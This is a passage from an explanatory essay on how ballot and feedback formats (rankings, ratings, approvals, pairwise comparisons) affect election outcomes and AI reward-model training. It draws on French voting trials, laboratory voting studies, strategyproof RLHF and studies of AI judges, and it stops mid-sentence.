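With the Borda count, a voter can hurt a strong rival of her favorite by "burying" it, which means ranking it last, below options she likes even less. She can also rank a compromise above her favorite to keep a worse option from winning.

In the 51–49 example, if everyone ranks sincerely, A wins the Borda count with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98. If three of the 49 people who like B best rank C first instead, C wins with 103. The 51 can respond by ranking C below B. If two of them do this, C drops to 101 and A wins again. But if all 51 do it, C drops to 52 and B, which they like least, wins with 146.

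Pairwise choices don't prevent this kind of manipulation. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal sampling ranks options by Borda count, so the same three people can put C on top by choosing it over B when they see that pair. A count of majority contests is safer here, because 51 people prefer A to each of the other options and the 49 can't change that. When no option is a majority's first choice, people can sometimes manipulate majority contests too, for example by creating a cycle.

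### What a median protects and what it gives up

In the 51–49 example, the median ratings are 7 for A, 6 for C and 3 for B. The 49 much prefer C to A. If they raised their ratings of C from 6 to 10, its mean would rise to 7.96 but its median would stay at 6, because changing a rating affects the median only when the rating moves from one side of it to the other.

Suppose X has a higher median rating than Y, but someone prefers Y and rated it above X. By changing her ratings, she can lower X's median only if she rated X at or above it, and raise Y's median only if she rated Y at or below it. She can't do both, because that would require her to have rated X above Y. With a mean, she could nearly always do both.

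Even so, one of the two may be enough to change the winner.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 7 | 9 |
| Second person | 8 | 6 |
| Third person | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 7 | 6 |

If the first person rates X at 0 instead of 7, X's median falls to 4 and her favorite, Y, wins. So majority judgment, the median-based system, reduces the reward for exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

Medians work better when people choose a level instead of rating separate options. Suppose five people say how much risk an assistant should let users take, and their preferred levels are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and median are both 5. If the person who wants 6 answers 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.8 but the median stays at 5. *Aggregation* presents this as a general result. If the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favorite, no one can gain by misreporting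 their favorite when the median is chosen.

The drawback of this protection is that an exaggerated zero and a sincere one have the same effect on the median. In the first medicine example, the median selects the short reply whether or not the majority exaggerates. Quadratic voting instead limits exaggeration by making people spend credits they could use on other questions.

### Strategic voting in the laboratory

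Developers may know that people could gain from a strategic response without knowing how many will give one. Researchers can measure this in laboratory elections, where they pay participants according to who wins and so know which result each person should want.

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) reports on elections held with 734 students in Lille, Montreal and Paris. Most groups had 21 or 63 voters. Five candidates had positions from 1 to 19 on a line, and each voter had a position between 0 and 20. Each voter received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between her position and the winner's. The groups voted four times in a row under each rule and saw the results after every vote.

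When people could name only one candidate, sincere voting correctly predicted 69% of votes in the first election but 45% in the fourth, as people learned to abandon candidates who couldn't win. Under approval voting, a simple strategic rule predicted about 87% of the yes-or-no answers. A voter who follows it approves everyone she prefers to the leading candidate, and approves the leader only if she prefers the leader to the runner-up. In the 51–49 example, if C leads and A is second, the 51 would follow this rule by withdrawing their approval from C, which makes A the winner.

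Participants approved a candidate while rejecting one they liked better in only 1.5% of the pairs the researchers checked. So people moved their cut-offs strategically while keeping their approvals consistent with their order of preference. When they ranked candidates for an instant runoff, they put about nine in ten pairs in their true order. Blais and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the strategy is easy to work out, and the best strategy for an instant runoff with five candidates is very hard to work out.

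Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested burying with the Borda count. In groups of three, 144 participants each gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options. One person in each group knew the others' preferences. If everyone voted sincerely, that person's second choice would beat her favorite by 10 points to 9. By giving her second choice only 1 point, she could make her favorite win and earn 14 units of the experiment's currency instead of 9, a gain of €1.50.

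Only 31% of informed voters voted sincerely, compared with 75% of uninformed voters. But many of the insincere rankings weren't attempts to get a better winner.

| What the informed person knew | Successful or attempted manipulation of the winner |
|---|---|
| The others' preferences and their actual votes | 50–52% of opportunities |
| Only the others' preferences | 11–17% |

Burying was risky for people who didn't know the actual votes. It left the top three options at 9, 8 and 8 points, so one unexpected vote could elect an option worth only 3 units. About 47% of these people instead ranked their second choice first, which made its victory more secure. Developers who read such a ranking as sincere would get the person's favorite wrong, even though she wasn't trying to beat anyone.

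Not every false ranking is strategic, since about a quarter of the uninformed voters also ranked the options falsely without knowing anything that could help them. Based on participants' comments, Kube and Puppe suspect that some felt they ought to do more in an experiment than report their preferences.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier compared approval voting, the Borda count and plurality voting, in which people name one option, with 5,820 participants in groups of 6, 30 or 1,200. Participants could see what each result would pay every type of voter. Sincerity was high under approval voting, but many votes were insincere under the other two rules. Sincerity seemed lower in the groups of 1,200 than in the laboratory, even though a single vote could hardly affect the result in a group that large.

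Approval voting's advantage comes partly from how sincerity is defined. With five options and no ties, five of the 31 ballots that approve at least one option are consistent with a person's preferences, but only one of 120 rankings is. A random ballot would therefore count as sincere 16% of the time with approvals and less than 1% of the time with rankings. In a smaller comparison of the same three rules, *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) found sincere votes most often under plurality and least often under the Borda count. The two studies' results differ on plurality, but neither supports the idea that people usually submit honest Borda rankings.

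Approval voting does worse in simulations than in the laboratory studies. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) estimated how often a group of voters, starting from sincere votes, could get a winner they all preferred by changing their votes together. Approval voting, score voting and the Borda count were among the most vulnerable of eight rules, and instant runoff was the least. The simulations measure what coordinated groups could do, while the laboratory studies measure what individuals did. Approval voting can do badly in the simulations and well in the laboratory because a group can change the winner by moving its members' approval cut-offs, and their votes still count as sincere.

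Strategic voting doesn't always make the result worse. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016), groups of seven voted eight times on four options. One option was everyone's second choice and offered the highest total payment. Under approval voting and the Borda count, voters usually elected it even when they knew only the earlier results, not each other's preferences. Under plurality voting, they almost never elected it without knowing each other's preferences.

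People may also treat a ballot differently when they are paid to prefer an outcome than when they care about it. In *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, people used different rating scales in similar ways in the laboratory but not in a trial held alongside the 2012 French presidential election.

### What respondents know in an AI consultation

People who compare two replies for an AI company usually don't see others' answers and can't tell how their own will affect the model. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, people in that position mostly answered honestly. Paid annotators may also have little stake in the result. But *Aggregation* warns that annotators may answer strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers will benefit them.

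People who answer honestly in a first consultation may not do so in later ones. Allisson and Brisset (2014), in *Une approche stratégique du vote*, criticize French voting trials for giving people no information about others' choices, which hides the strategic side of voting. A developer that repeats a consultation and publishes the results gives respondents some of that information. It also gives advocacy groups and companies a reason to tell their supporters how to answer.

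Such a group could exploit the consensus score that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used for their public constitution, because the score's protection for small groups also gives a few organized members more power to block statements. In the earlier example with groups of 700 and 300 people, statement Y had 86% agreement in each group and scored 0.74, just above the constitution's cut-off of 0.723. If six people in the smaller group withdraw their agreement, the score falls to 0.722 and the statement fails. The same drop would take 14 people in the larger group. The constitution had room for 95 ideas, so blocking one statement could also make room for another that the group preferred.

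Public rankings of chatbots show that the risk is real when money or prestige depends on the result. Researchers have shown that people can often recognize an anonymous chatbot from its replies and raise its position by voting for it whenever it appears. Developers have also tested several private versions of a model and published only the best score. Even if ten versions are equally good, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Limits on repeated voting can help against the first kind of manipulation but not the second, which needs no dishonest votes.

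Developers can make manipulation harder and less rewarding by recruiting a random sample instead of letting anyone join, not showing running totals, and varying which questions people see. These measures also make it harder for the public to check how the developers reached their result.

### Training that resists strategic answers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who answer comparisons to influence the trained model. In one example, one annotator cares only about the replies' detail and the other only about their courtesy (the feature names are added here). Reply a has half a unit of each, and reply b has three quarters of a unit of detail but no courtesy.

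| | Reply a | Reply b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first annotator, who wants detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second annotator, who wants courtesy | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first annotator pretends | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the pretended values | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first annotator gets her favorite, reply b, by answering as if she disliked courtesy as much as she likes detail. She never has to state a number. The developer uses her choices to estimate how much she values each feature, so she can exaggerate by choosing against courteous replies. Collecting only forced choices therefore doesn't prevent exaggeration if developers use them to infer strength of preference.

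Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, she does this by overstating her view on a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including her.

Completely removing the incentive to exaggerate also greatly reduces the average benefit that a training method can guarantee. With k annotators, any method under which honesty is always best can guarantee at most 1/k of the highest possible average benefit, or 1% for 100 annotators. The proof uses Gibbard's work, which shows that such a method can do little other than follow one annotator or choose between two fixed replies.

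The random draw described earlier shows how the loss can become so large. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favorite that is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Picking one person's favorite at random gives an average benefit of 0.01, about a hundredth of what the compromise offers. This is a worst case, and in the 51–49 example the draw achieves 77% of the best average rating.

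Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to misstate preferences in exchange for a better result. Their method separately estimates how much weight each annotator gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators instead of the mean. Suppose three people's true weights on courtesy are 0, 1 and 1. If the first person claims −100, the median stays at 1, while the mean falls from 0.67 to −32.67. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also finds the range of weights that fit each person's answers and chooses the model that does best under the least favorable medians in that range.

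The most an annotator can gain by misstating her preferences shrinks as she answers more questions, in proportion to 1/√n for n answers, provided that the questions cover the possible behaviors well. The bound on the loss in average benefit has two parts, which grow in proportion to

√(d/k) and k · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, leaving out logarithmic factors and how well the questions cover the best model's behavior. More annotators reduce the first part but increase the second. To keep the second part constant with twice as many annotators, each of them has to answer four times as many questions. The guarantee therefore suits a panel whose members each answer many questions better than a large public consultation in which each person answers only a few.

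It also depends on strong assumptions. A person's benefit must be a weighted sum of known features, and developers must be able to set each feature independently within its range. This means a model could always be more courteous without being less detailed, which rules out many of the conflicts that people disagree about. The median weight must also approach the mean weight as the number of annotators grows. This last assumption fails in the first medicine example, where most people slightly dislike the warning and a minority badly needs it.

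Other researchers try to give people a reason to answer honestly without using medians. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that some have designed payments that reward truthful answers, but consider this approach often impractical. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan instead give the most accurate annotator more weight over time. That can work when a question has a correct answer, but on a question of values it might reduce the influence of people who honestly disagree with the majority.

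## Whether the ballot changes the result in elections

During French presidential elections since 2002, researchers have set up extra polling booths near the official ones. After casting their real vote, people could cast a second, non-binding vote on the same candidates using an approval, graded or ranked ballot. In the first round of the official election, each voter names one candidate, and if nobody gets a majority, the top two go to a runoff.

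### The 2002 election

In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right shocked many people by narrowly beating the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, and reaching the runoff against President Jacques Chirac. *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections* (Laslier, 2009) describes an approval vote held that day at one polling station in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and five in Orsay, near Paris. Of the 3,346 people who voted officially, 2,597 (78%) took part. They approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates, and only 11% approved exactly one.

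The participants weren't representative, even of their own polling stations. At one station in Orsay, 88 people voted for Le Pen in the official election but only 63 approved him in the trial, so at least 25 of his voters either didn't take part or didn't approve him.

The researchers corrected for this with a model that gives each candidate a "lever", a number for how well the candidate turns approval into official votes. They assumed that a voter who approves several candidates chooses each of them with a probability proportional to the candidate's lever. Le Pen's lever was 1.16 and that of François Bayrou, a centrist, was 0.49, so someone who approved only these two would have a 70% chance of voting for Le Pen. They used the model and the official national results to estimate how many people nationwide would have approved each candidate.

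| Candidate | Official first-round vote | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chirac | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| Le Pen | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| Jospin | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Bayrou | 6.8% | 27.1% |

Chirac wins under both ballots, but Le Pen drops from second place in the official vote to fourth under approval voting. Laslier thinks Le Pen could also have come third, and says the correction method is far from satisfactory with so few polling stations. In Gy-les-Nonains, where less correction was needed because 92% of voters took part, Le Pen came second. He had tied with Chirac there in the official vote, but his approval was 33% and Chirac's was 38%.

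### The 2007 election

In the 2007 French presidential election, Nicolas Sarkozy beat the Socialist Ségolène Royal in the runoff. François Bayrou had finished third in the first round with 18.6% of the vote, but he might have won under another ballot format.

Voters in Faches-Thumesnil, a northern town whose official result was close to the national one, ranked the candidates. Balinski and Laraki (2011) report in *Election by Majority Judgment* that, based on these rankings, Bayrou beats Sarkozy by 52% to 48%, Royal by 60% to 40% and Le Pen by 80% to 20%. He is therefore the Condorcet winner among the four main candidates, and he also wins a Borda count limited to those four. Two national polls gave him 54% and 55% against Sarkozy.

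Balinski and Laraki ran their own trial at three polling stations in Orsay, where voters gave each candidate one of six grades from "Excellent" to "to Reject". According to *Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment*, a page by campaigners for score voting, 74% of voters took part and Bayrou came first by both the average and the median grade. He was more popular in Orsay than in the rest of the country, with 25.5% of the town's official vote, but he still finished third there, as he did nationally, behind Royal and Sarkozy.

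Rankings and grades both favored Bayrou, whom the official vote eliminated. The rankings and grades came from different voters in different towns, so their agreement is only rough evidence that choosing between rankings and ratings matters less than asking voters about more than one candidate. A third of the voters in Orsay did not single out a favorite, which a ranking without ties would have forced them to do.

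In a third trial, 2,836 people in three other places filled in an approval ballot and also graded the candidates 0, 1 or 2. They made up 62% of those who voted officially, as Baujard and Igersheim (2010) report in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*. Laslier writes that both methods favored centrist candidates compared with the official system.

People had little trouble filling in the new ballots, and only 23 approval ballots were spoiled. Of the 1,174 people who said whether they were satisfied with having taken part, 89% said yes. However, people who disliked the idea could walk past the booths. Of the 150 who named something they disliked, half named the voting methods.

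### The 2012 election

The 2012 trial gives the most detailed comparison. At five polling stations in Louvigny, Saint-Étienne and Strasbourg, 2,340 of 4,319 voters (54%) cast both an approval ballot and a graded one. The grades were −1, 0 and 1 in Louvigny, 0, 1 and 2 in Saint-Étienne, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, used the 1,294 ballots on which people also reported their official vote. Of these people, 41% had voted for the Socialist François Hollande, compared with 29% nationally. The researchers therefore weighted the ballots so that each candidate's share of official votes in the sample matched the national result.

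In Strasbourg, a ballot from a Marine Le Pen voter had a weight of 4.67, and one from a Hollande voter had a weight of 0.69. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the few Le Pen voters who took part, who may have been more open to other candidates than those who did not.

The table shows how the six leading candidates of the ten did. The ranks for the graded ballots come from *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of the same trial.

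| Candidate | Official vote | Approved by | Official rank | Approval rank | Rank with 0, 1, 2 | Rank with 0 to 20 | Rank with −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.6% | 49.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 27.2% | 40.5% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9% | 27.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Mélenchon | 11.1% | 39.1% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayrou | 9.1% | 39.2% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
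| Joly | 2.3% | 26.7% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Hollande, who won the real election, also wins under every format, but the order behind him changes a great deal. Bayrou has a third as many official votes as Sarkozy but nearly as many approvals. Eva Joly, the Green candidate, is far behind Le Pen in the official vote but almost level with her in approvals.

### Which candidates gain

Baujard and colleagues divide the leading candidates into two kinds. "Exclusive" candidates, such as Sarkozy and Le Pen, have firm supporters, but most other people strongly reject them. "Inclusive" candidates, such as Hollande, Bayrou and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, also get some support from people who vote for someone else. Only 12% of those who hadn't voted for Le Pen approved her, and 19% of those who hadn't voted for Sarkozy approved him. For the three inclusive candidates, the figure was 30% to 33%.

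Single-choice voting helps exclusive candidates, while approval voting and ratings help inclusive ones. Mélenchon, who stood well to the left, gained about as much as the centrist Bayrou, so the effect isn't simply a bias toward the political center.

Part of the difference arises because people can support several candidates on an approval or graded ballot. The rest comes from strategic voting in the official election, where people abandon candidates who seem unlikely to reach the runoff. The trials therefore probably overstate how much the format alone would change the result of a consultation in which nobody worries about wasting a vote.

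The format can also affect what people conclude about the public. The official results of the 2017 French presidential election suggested that voters were rejecting the existing parties. According to Baujard's *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, the approval ballots instead suggest that the barriers between political camps, and between traditional and populist parties, were weakening in voters' minds. A single-choice ballot can't show this because voters can't use it to support candidates from two camps.

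### Negative grades

The scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 should rank candidates in the same order by average grade if people treat the scales alike, but in 2012 people did not. The average grade over all candidates was 0.82 on the −1, 0, 1 scale after adding 1 to each grade, compared with 0.56 on the 0, 1, 2 scale.

One reason was that the researchers counted blanks as 0, which is the lowest grade on the positive scale and the middle grade on the negative one. This helped little-known candidates on the negative scale. But voters also gave more top grades on that scale, which blanks can't explain. Joly, for example, got the top grade from 20% of voters on the negative scale and 8% on the positive one.

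People seem to have wanted to give something positive to everyone they approved. On the negative scale, where only the top grade is positive, 73% of voters gave that grade to every candidate they approved. On the positive scale, 53% gave the middle grade to at least one they approved. Many people were also reluctant to give −1 to candidates they didn't support, except Le Pen and Sarkozy. Le Pen's average hardly changed while others' rose, so she dropped to eighth place, behind three minor candidates.

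Baujard and colleagues calculated that a top grade on the negative scale would have to count for at least 7.5 points instead of 1 to put Le Pen back above all the minor candidates. Even then, the order of the leading candidates would differ from the order on the positive scale.

Since each scale was used in a different city, differences between the cities could explain some of this. The 2017 trial addressed this problem by assigning scales at random within the same polling stations, and it counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports results from 1,016 people in Strasbourg, about 250 for each of four scales. The averages for the two three-grade scales are below, with 1 added to those on the negative scale.

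| Candidate | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

These averages aren't weighted to match the country, so they show the effect of the scale and not how France would have voted. Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, was level with Le Pen on the positive scale and had twice her score on the negative scale. All six minor candidates gained significantly. Blanks can't explain the gains this time, because people had to mark a 0 to avoid giving a candidate −1.

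Even first place changed, from Mélenchon to the Socialist Benoît Hamon. That may be chance, since the gaps are small and Mélenchon led on both four-grade scales. The gains of minor candidates are much firmer evidence, because nearly all of them appeared again with four grades.

### Longer scales

The number of grades mattered less than their labels. In 2012, people who could use any grade from 0 to 20 gave a 0 in 42% of cases and a 20 in only 3%. About two thirds of their grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. After grouping the 21 grades into three equal ranges, the researchers found almost the same distribution as on the three-grade scale.

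| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 60.7% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| 0 to 20, in three groups | 59.7% | 23.3% | 17.0% |

A scale can have too few grades or too many. With three grades, almost a third of voters gave the same grade to a candidate they approved and one they didn't, so the scale was too coarse to separate them. With 21 grades, only 9% did this, but 8.9% contradicted themselves by grading a candidate they hadn't approved above one they had, compared with 3 to 4% on the short scales. Baujard and colleagues suggest that about nine grades would suit most voters better than 21.

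The 2017 trial also compared a four-grade scale with a six-grade scale, neither with negative grades, among 661 people in Hérouville-Saint-Clair. Most candidates' average grades, as a share of the maximum, were about the same on both scales. Some little-known candidates did better on the six-grade scale. François Asselineau's average, for example, rose from 6% of the maximum to 9%.

| How people graded | Four grades | Six grades |
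|---|---|---|
| Used the full range from lowest to highest | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Used only the lowest and highest grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |

Few voters in the experiment used only the two ends of the scale, although the theory of strategic voting predicts that they would. But the experimental vote couldn't affect the election result, and Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if such a scale became official.

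They also regret that a longer scale makes people's influence less equal. On a six-grade scale, someone whose grades run from 0 to 3 adds 3 points to the gap between her favorite and least favorite candidates, while someone who uses the whole scale adds 5. That is fair only if the first person cares less about the difference, which the ballots can't show.

### Choosing several public projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The vote selects a set of projects instead of a single winner, which makes it more like choosing principles for an AI. Most people in the survey mentioned earlier preferred distributing points to ranking, but that reflects how the formats feel to use, and a more expressive format doesn't necessarily lead to better projects.

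An invented example shows how the ballot format can change which projects get funded. A town has €90,000, which would pay for either a swimming pool or three smaller projects (benches, trees and bicycle racks) at €30,000 each. Of 100 residents, 40 badly want the pool but would be happy with the smaller projects. The other 60 want all three smaller projects but not the pool. The town funds projects in order of support until the money runs out.

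| Format | Pool | Each small project | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40 | 100 | The three small projects |
| Ranking, counted by Borda | 120 | 160 | The three small projects |
| Ten points each | 400 | 200 | The pool |

The table assumes that the small projects are equally popular and that the pool's 40 supporters give it all their points. The pool wins on points because the majority divides its points among three projects. If the town combined the small projects into one proposal, that proposal would win by 600 points to 400. Points would similarly disadvantage an idea that appears in several versions on a list of AI principles, but approval votes would not.

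### From candidates to rules for an AI

Hollande came first under every format in 2012, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer who needs only one winner. But a constitution contains many principles, and the French results varied most below first place. If a developer had to keep the top three of the ten candidates in 2012, the official vote would keep Hollande, Sarkozy and Le Pen. Approval and the grades 0, 1 and 2 would replace Le Pen with Bayrou, and the other two scales would also replace Sarkozy with Mélenchon.

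Most French voters already had an opinion of the main candidates, but many respondents in an AI consultation first see a principle when they have to judge it. Principles may therefore be more like the minor candidates, whose scores depended most on the labels and on how blanks were treated. Suppose 60 people agree with one statement, 10 disagree and 30 pass, while 65 agree with a second statement and 35 disagree. The second wins if developers count only agreement, but the first wins by 50 to 30 if they subtract disagreement. The score behind Anthropic's public constitution treats a pass like a disagreement, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage.

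The lack of consequences limits what the trials can show about binding elections. It is less of a problem for AI consultations, where people also can't see how their answer will affect the result and have no runoff to think about. The findings on how people use grades may therefore carry over better than the large gaps between official and experimental results.

Correcting for who takes part will be harder for AI developers than it was for the French researchers, who knew how the whole country had voted and could weight their ballots to match. Nobody has an official count of the public's views on AI behavior, so developers can usually match a sample to the public only on characteristics such as age, gender and region. People of the same age and region may still differ in how much they trust AI companies, and those who trust them least may be the least likely to answer.

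Developers can also rewrite the options, which election officials can't do. A principle that many people reject may become acceptable with an exception or a clearer limit. Approval votes and ratings can show which principles need rewriting because, unlike rankings, they record how many people object to each one.

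## How the format changes what a trained model learns

An election ends with the count, but a trained model has to extend people's answers to replies that nobody has judged, so the format has more ways to affect the result. People may answer rating and comparison questions differently. Developers also usually fit the two kinds of answer with different loss functions, the formulas whose values training tries to minimize. Whoever tests the finished model has to choose a format again. An experiment that changes all of these together can show that the format matters, but not which change is responsible.

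### The same replies, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early experiment on models that are now long out of date. They took 500 pairs of replies written by Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the replies in each pair and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's answers to each question and checked whether the reply with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

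| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| The formats favor opposite replies | 14.2% |
| Only the ratings give a tie | 27.5% |
| Only the comparison gives a tie | 17.5% |

The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs, but only 14.2% of all pairs were reversals. The other 45% had a tie in just one format. Rounding probably produced some of these ties, since average ratings of 5.7 and 6.3 both become 6. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

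Some of this disagreement would have appeared with a single format, because different people answered the two questions. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". The match was 62.7%, and the match between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is about 63%. This benchmark is rough, since one person's answers are noisier than three people's combined, but it means the format can't explain all of the 59% disagreement.

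In a further test, annotators saw both replies together and rated each one. The resulting order differed from the order given by separate ratings for 58% of pairs, although both groups used the same seven-point scale. So either seeing a rival reply changes people's ratings about as much as switching to a comparison does, or much of the disagreement is noise.

The annotators' explanations suggest that some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is real. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither reply contained a blank. People who rated the replies checked them against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared the replies side by side chose the second. One of them said it managed "to make a riddle out of it", while the first was boring.

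### Training on each kind of answer

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons to test whether such differences affect a trained model. They had too few human answers, so they used 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The first reward model learned to predict each rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, by minimizing the squared error. The second used the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no term for ties, so they left ties out.

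Alpaca then generated 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. People compared these picks with replies from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, and a tie counted as half a win. Randomly chosen Alpaca replies won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those picked by the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% for those picked by the one trained on comparisons.

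The result changed when evaluators rated each reply separately and the higher rating counted as the win.

| Reward model trained on | Gain over a random reply, evaluators compare | Gain over a random reply, evaluators rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on ratings gained about the same in both tests. The extra gain from comparisons appeared only when evaluators were comparing.

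Ties explain little of this. Rating scales produce more ties, and counting each as half a win pulls all the win rates toward 50%. But if ties were as common here as in the 500 pairs, an 11.2-point gain would shrink only to about 9.6 points. More likely, people look for different things in the two formats. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns to favor qualities that decide side-by-side choices, such as a livelier style, and evaluators who compare replies respond to the same qualities. Someone who rates a single reply may pay more attention to whether it follows the instructions.

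A win rate over 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the last column could easily be due to chance. Even the 5.9-point gap between the two models under comparison isn't overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

The two reward models differed in their loss functions as well as their data. Bansal and colleagues separated these effects by converting the ratings into comparisons and training another model on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. This version used a smaller reward model, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003.

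| Data | Loss function | Evaluator compares | Evaluator rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings, converted to comparisons | Bradley–Terry | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Ratings | Squared error | 43.9% | 47.7% |

Changing only the loss function (bottom row to middle row) moved the win rates by 1.1 and 1.7 points, while changing only the data (middle row to top row) moved them by 2.3 and 4.0 points. The question asked therefore seems to have mattered more than the loss function, even though the conversion discarded more than half of the pairs as ties. The standard errors are about 2 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

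GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the training answers here, so its evaluations may have been biased toward replies chosen by a model trained to imitate it. That bias can't explain the first experiment, where the human evaluators showed the same pattern but had supplied no training data.

In both of these tests, the reward models only chose among replies that Alpaca had already written. When the researchers trained Alpaca itself on the chosen replies, each format still did better in its own test, but the differences shrank to about a point. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged by comparing replies, training on the comparison-based choices gave a win rate of 43.3%, against 42.0% for the rating-based choices. When it judged by rating them, the win rates were 43.0% and 44.0%.

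### Tests that favor their own format

Most tests of reward models consist of comparisons, so if a test favors models trained in its own format, models trained on comparisons start with an advantage. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that many reward models produce pairwise judgments, so their benchmarks use the same setup, and developers may be overlooking the benefits of continuous scores. The bias can also favor ratings. Whitfill and Slocum's training on stated values hardly helped on ordinary comparisons but helped more when the test weighted each pair by its stated value.

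The choice of format matters more now that developers use AI judges both to supply training data and to evaluate the trained model. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open language models as judges. They took the reply that a judge had ranked lower, rewrote it to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the replies, but in only 9% when they scored each reply separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For flattery alone, the figures were 34.9% and 9.7%.

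A low rate of change isn't good in itself, since a judge that gave every reply a 5 would never change its scores. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges on replies that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the right answer. Judges that scored the replies separately gave equal scores in 85 to 93% of cases, while judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2 to 7%, although the instructions allowed one.

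*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of replies differed by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's differed by 0.36. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners when they had to compare the replies, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner often changed between repeated comparisons.

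Constitutional AI relies on a language model to judge pairs of replies, and the judge can misapply a principle the public approved. It might, for example, apply a principle about honesty by choosing the more confident reply. Developers could have the judge score each reply separately, whether the public used ratings or forced choice. They could also repeat the comparisons and discard those where the winner changes.

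### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected a better-matched dataset. Paid annotators rated each of two replies to the same prompt on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, then said which reply was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't call the two equal, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences, but they could reject both as invalid.

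Ratings and preferences agreed far more than in Bansal and colleagues' study. The difference between two replies' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. Each annotator saw both replies while rating them and then gave both kinds of answer, which made it possible to keep the answers consistent. The researchers also removed outlying answers. Much of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from noise, from showing replies separately, and from using different people for ratings and preferences.

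When annotators compared two replies with the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Together with the results on AI judges, this suggests that comparing replies brings out small differences, whether or not they matter.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these answers, all starting from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. They tested three ways of using the comparisons. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference. A second version requires a larger gap in reward for a stronger preference. A third multiplies the loss for each pair by its strength m:

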